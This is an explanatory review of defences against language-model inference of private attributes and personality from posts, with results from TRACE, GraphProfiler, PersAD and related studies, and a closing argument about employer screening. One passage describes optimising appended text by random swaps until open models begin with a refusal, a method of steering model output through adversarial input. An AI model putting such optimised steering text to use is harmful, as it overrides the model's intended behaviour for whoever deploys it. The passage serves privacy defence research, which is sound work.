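Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) made these edits more precise with a method called TRACE, described in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*. Suppose someone posts, "Third night shift on the ward this week, and the last tram was packed." A small language model reads the post and a question about the writer's occupation. The program then measures the model's attention, which is the weight it puts on each word just before answering, and lists the words with the most weight, which might be "ward" and "shift".

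A larger model also guesses the occupation and writes out its reasoning, for example that night shifts on a ward suggest a nurse. It then uses the word list and the reasoning to edit the post, perhaps to "Third late finish this week, and the journey home was packed." The program repeats the process on the edited text.

Yan and colleagues tested TRACE on invented comments labelled with eight attributes, including age, income and location. The table shows how often different models inferred these attributes correctly.

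| Model making the guess | Original text | Edited by GPT-3.5 | Edited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 54% | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 28% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 34% | 24% |

The stronger models still inferred about a quarter to a third of the attributes. On a second set of invented profiles, GPT-4o and Gemini were right about 34 to 42 percent of the time after editing. Newer models may infer more.

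The method worked best on facts that depend on a few telling words. Against a larger version of Llama 2, it reduced correct guesses about location from 74 to 7 percent, but those about income only from 51 to 41 percent. Yan and colleagues did not test personality, but it may be more like income, because the clues can be spread across everything a person writes.

A language model checked the edited texts for meaning, readability and invented content, and gave them average scores of about 81 to 87 out of 100. These averages can hide losses that matter to the writer. For example, friends who read the edited post about the tram would no longer learn that its author works in a hospital.

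Yan and colleagues also tried leaving the post intact and appending text that makes a model refuse to answer. Their program swaps pieces of this text at random and keeps changes that make the reply more likely to begin with "I", followed by a word such as "cannot". On four open models, the added text cut accuracy to below 7 percent. If the person asking guessed at random after each refusal, the success rate would be about 13 to 18 percent.

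The search needs access to the model's word probabilities, so the researchers could not use it on GPT-4o or Gemini. Anyone who notices the odd ending can also delete it before asking the model.

### Removing only the revealing posts

GraphProfiler is more selective. It stores each post separately and uses GPT-4o to extract a network of people, places, habits and the connections between them, with each item linked to its original post. When asked for a user's age, the program retrieves the relevant items, makes a guess and cites the posts behind it. For the Reddit users, it typically cited about 3 percent of their posts.

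Deleting those posts helped less than that small percentage might suggest. Khan and colleagues chose 30 Reddit users whose age or sex the program had inferred correctly, removed the cited posts and ran it again. The program was still right 73 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent after they removed the same number of random posts. That difference of about 15 percentage points is only nine inferences if the test covered both attributes for all 30 people.

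Long posting histories can reveal the same fact many times. Someone who deletes a post about a school reunion because it hints at their age may have mentioned their children's ages in ten others. Khan and colleagues suggest repeating the process, but each round removes more of what the person wanted to say. The program also has to index the user's whole history first, and a stranger could use the same index to profile them. None of this protects posts that somebody has already copied.

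### Rewriting to hide personality

A few studies have tested ways to protect against personality inference specifically. Sui, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Personality Privacy Protection Method of Social Users Based on Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a text generator to rewrite posts, keeping their meaning while weakening signals of the writer's personality. A personality classifier's accuracy fell by 20 percent on the rewritten posts.

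Language models have since made this easier. In *PersAD*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model with knowledge from psychology books to rewrite posts so that they suggested a different personality. They report that their protection success rate improved by about 42 to 46 percent on average, more than three times the result of older methods. The tool scored between 84 and 88 percent on their measure of how often at least two parts of the profile change.

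However, changing an inferred label gives the reader a false impression, for example that an introvert is an extravert. *Sanitization or Deception?* (2026) warns that flipping a label, rather than making the inference less confident, may give an illusion of privacy and create new risks, for example in employment screening. The warning also applies to Frikha, Walha and colleagues' *IncogniText*, a tool designed to make a model guess private attributes wrongly.

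Reversing a program's answers can 

correct a wrong profile. If a program correctly classifies 60 percent of people as introverts or extraverts, a tool that reversed every answer would make those classifications wrong but correct the other 40 percent. Someone who knew that a person used the tool could reverse the answer again to recover the original.

Many people already have a chatbot polish their writing, which also hides a little of their personality. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had three language models rewrite 2,348 essays by people who had taken a Big Five test. The average F1 score of classifiers trained on the original essays fell from 0.658 to 0.602. Random guessing scored 0.514, so the rewriting removed about two fifths of the classifiers' advantage over guessing. *Secret Keepers* (2024) likewise found that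 rewriting weakened the signs of an author's traits without removing them.

Rewriting mostly preserved the text's meaning, but it also preserved some clues to personality. For example, swearing was still related to openness and conscientiousness, but the link between long words and openness disappeared. Training a classifier on rewritten text might recover part of the lost accuracy.

Polishing essays also made classifiers more likely to judge their writers open, agreeable and introverted. Extraversion ratings shifted similarly in Koizumi and colleagues' résumé study. After a model tailored the résumés to a job, the three models judging them changed 52 ratings from high to low extraversion and only 22 from low to high. An applicant who uses AI to sound more professional could therefore look less sociable to the employer's software.

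Sourati and colleagues also warn that if everyone's writing becomes more alike, researchers and clinicians may find it harder to notice signs of depression or suicidal thoughts.

### What model providers can refuse

Profiling already conflicts with at least one large provider's rules. OpenAI's help page *Political campaigning restrictions* says the company's usage policies restrict using its tools to "evaluate or classify individuals" by their social behaviour or personal traits, and specifically mentions profiling and inferring sensitive attributes.

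Models have not applied such rules consistently. Chen and colleagues found that, with web search on, most of the commercial models they tested refused none of their profiling requests. Letting the models reason first did not change how often they refused. With the researchers' own profiling system, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused about one request in 30. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

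Yan and colleagues point out that requests to infer personality from text rarely trigger a refusal because they look harmless. A novelist checking how a character comes across could use almost the same prompt as a recruiter assessing an applicant's posts. Refusing every such request would block the novelist, as well as people who want feedback on their own writing.

Providers can also act after someone misuses a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes accounts that the company banned because their users appeared to be developing tools for large-scale monitoring or seeking in-depth profiles. A recruiter who pastes in one person's posts is much harder to notice. No provider can ban someone who runs an open model on their own computer, as Koizumi and colleagues did to keep the résumés private.

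### What researchers can restrict

Researchers can limit who gets the data. Khan and colleagues used PANDORA under its access terms, reported only combined results and did not republish comments or usernames. The forum dataset on Kaggle has circulated publicly since 2017. Restrictions protect the people in a dataset but make it harder for others to check a study. They do little to stop people from using a chatbot to profile someone, which requires no labelled data.

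Some papers from 2025 and 2026 discuss misuse. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a test for tools that detect privacy leaks, warns that it could help with profiling or surveillance. It contains no real personal records and asks developers to show users the uncertainty and evidence behind each result. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their program could strengthen the attacks it is meant to reveal. Among the personality studies, those by Di Cursi and colleagues and by Leberecht and colleagues also include warnings.

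Other ethics statements are narrower. Yan and colleagues' statement covers their good intentions and how they anonymised their data, but not whether someone could use their method of finding revealing words to profile people. Koizumi and colleagues' statement covers authorship and the handling of résumés, though the rest of their paper discusses harm to applicants at length.

Most of these papers are about privacy, so they probably discuss misuse more than papers that aim only for higher accuracy. A warning about misuse also does not bind anyone who downloads the code. QuasiLeak-Bench comes with its data, prompts, training instructions and a public leaderboard. Other researchers can use this material to check and improve the work, but it is also available to would-be profilers.

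### Whether employers should stop

Koizumi and colleagues argue that even a correct inference about an applicant's personality can lead to stereotyping, so greater accuracy would not solve the main problem with making such inferences. An applicant has some chance to correct a bad impression in an interview, but automated screening removes that chance. They also cite a survey of 448 computer science students, who thought automated hiring was less fair than human judgment and were unwilling to take part in it.

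The small benefit to employers strengthens the case for stopping. Suppose an employer already uses structured interviews and adds personality scores inferred from posts. If the two measures are unrelated, the combined correlation with job performance is

√(0.42² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.426

Profiling every applicant would raise the correlation from 0.42 to 0.426. If the interview already gave the employer some of the same information, the gain would normally be even smaller.

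Defenders can reply that a ban would not make hiring neutral, because recruiters would still look applicants up and form impressions. Recruiters' judgments of personality are often worse than the software's. An assessment with the applicant's consent, published evidence and outside audits could be fairer than a manager's private opinion of someone's Facebook page.

An employer can use a regulated assessment that doesn't draw on social media. A questionnaire about behaviour at work predicts performance better than traits inferred from posts, and the applicant knows what the employer is measuring. Consent is also more meaningful when it covers an hour of questions rather than ten years of posts, though an applicant who needs the job may feel unable to refuse either.

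On present evidence, employers should stop using traits inferred from posts to choose between applicants. This recommendation could change if a vendor showed that its scores improve on structured interviews for the job in question without unfairly disadvantaging any group. An employer's rule against using inferred traits would also have to cover general chatbots, because a manager could paste an applicant's posts into one and get the same profile.
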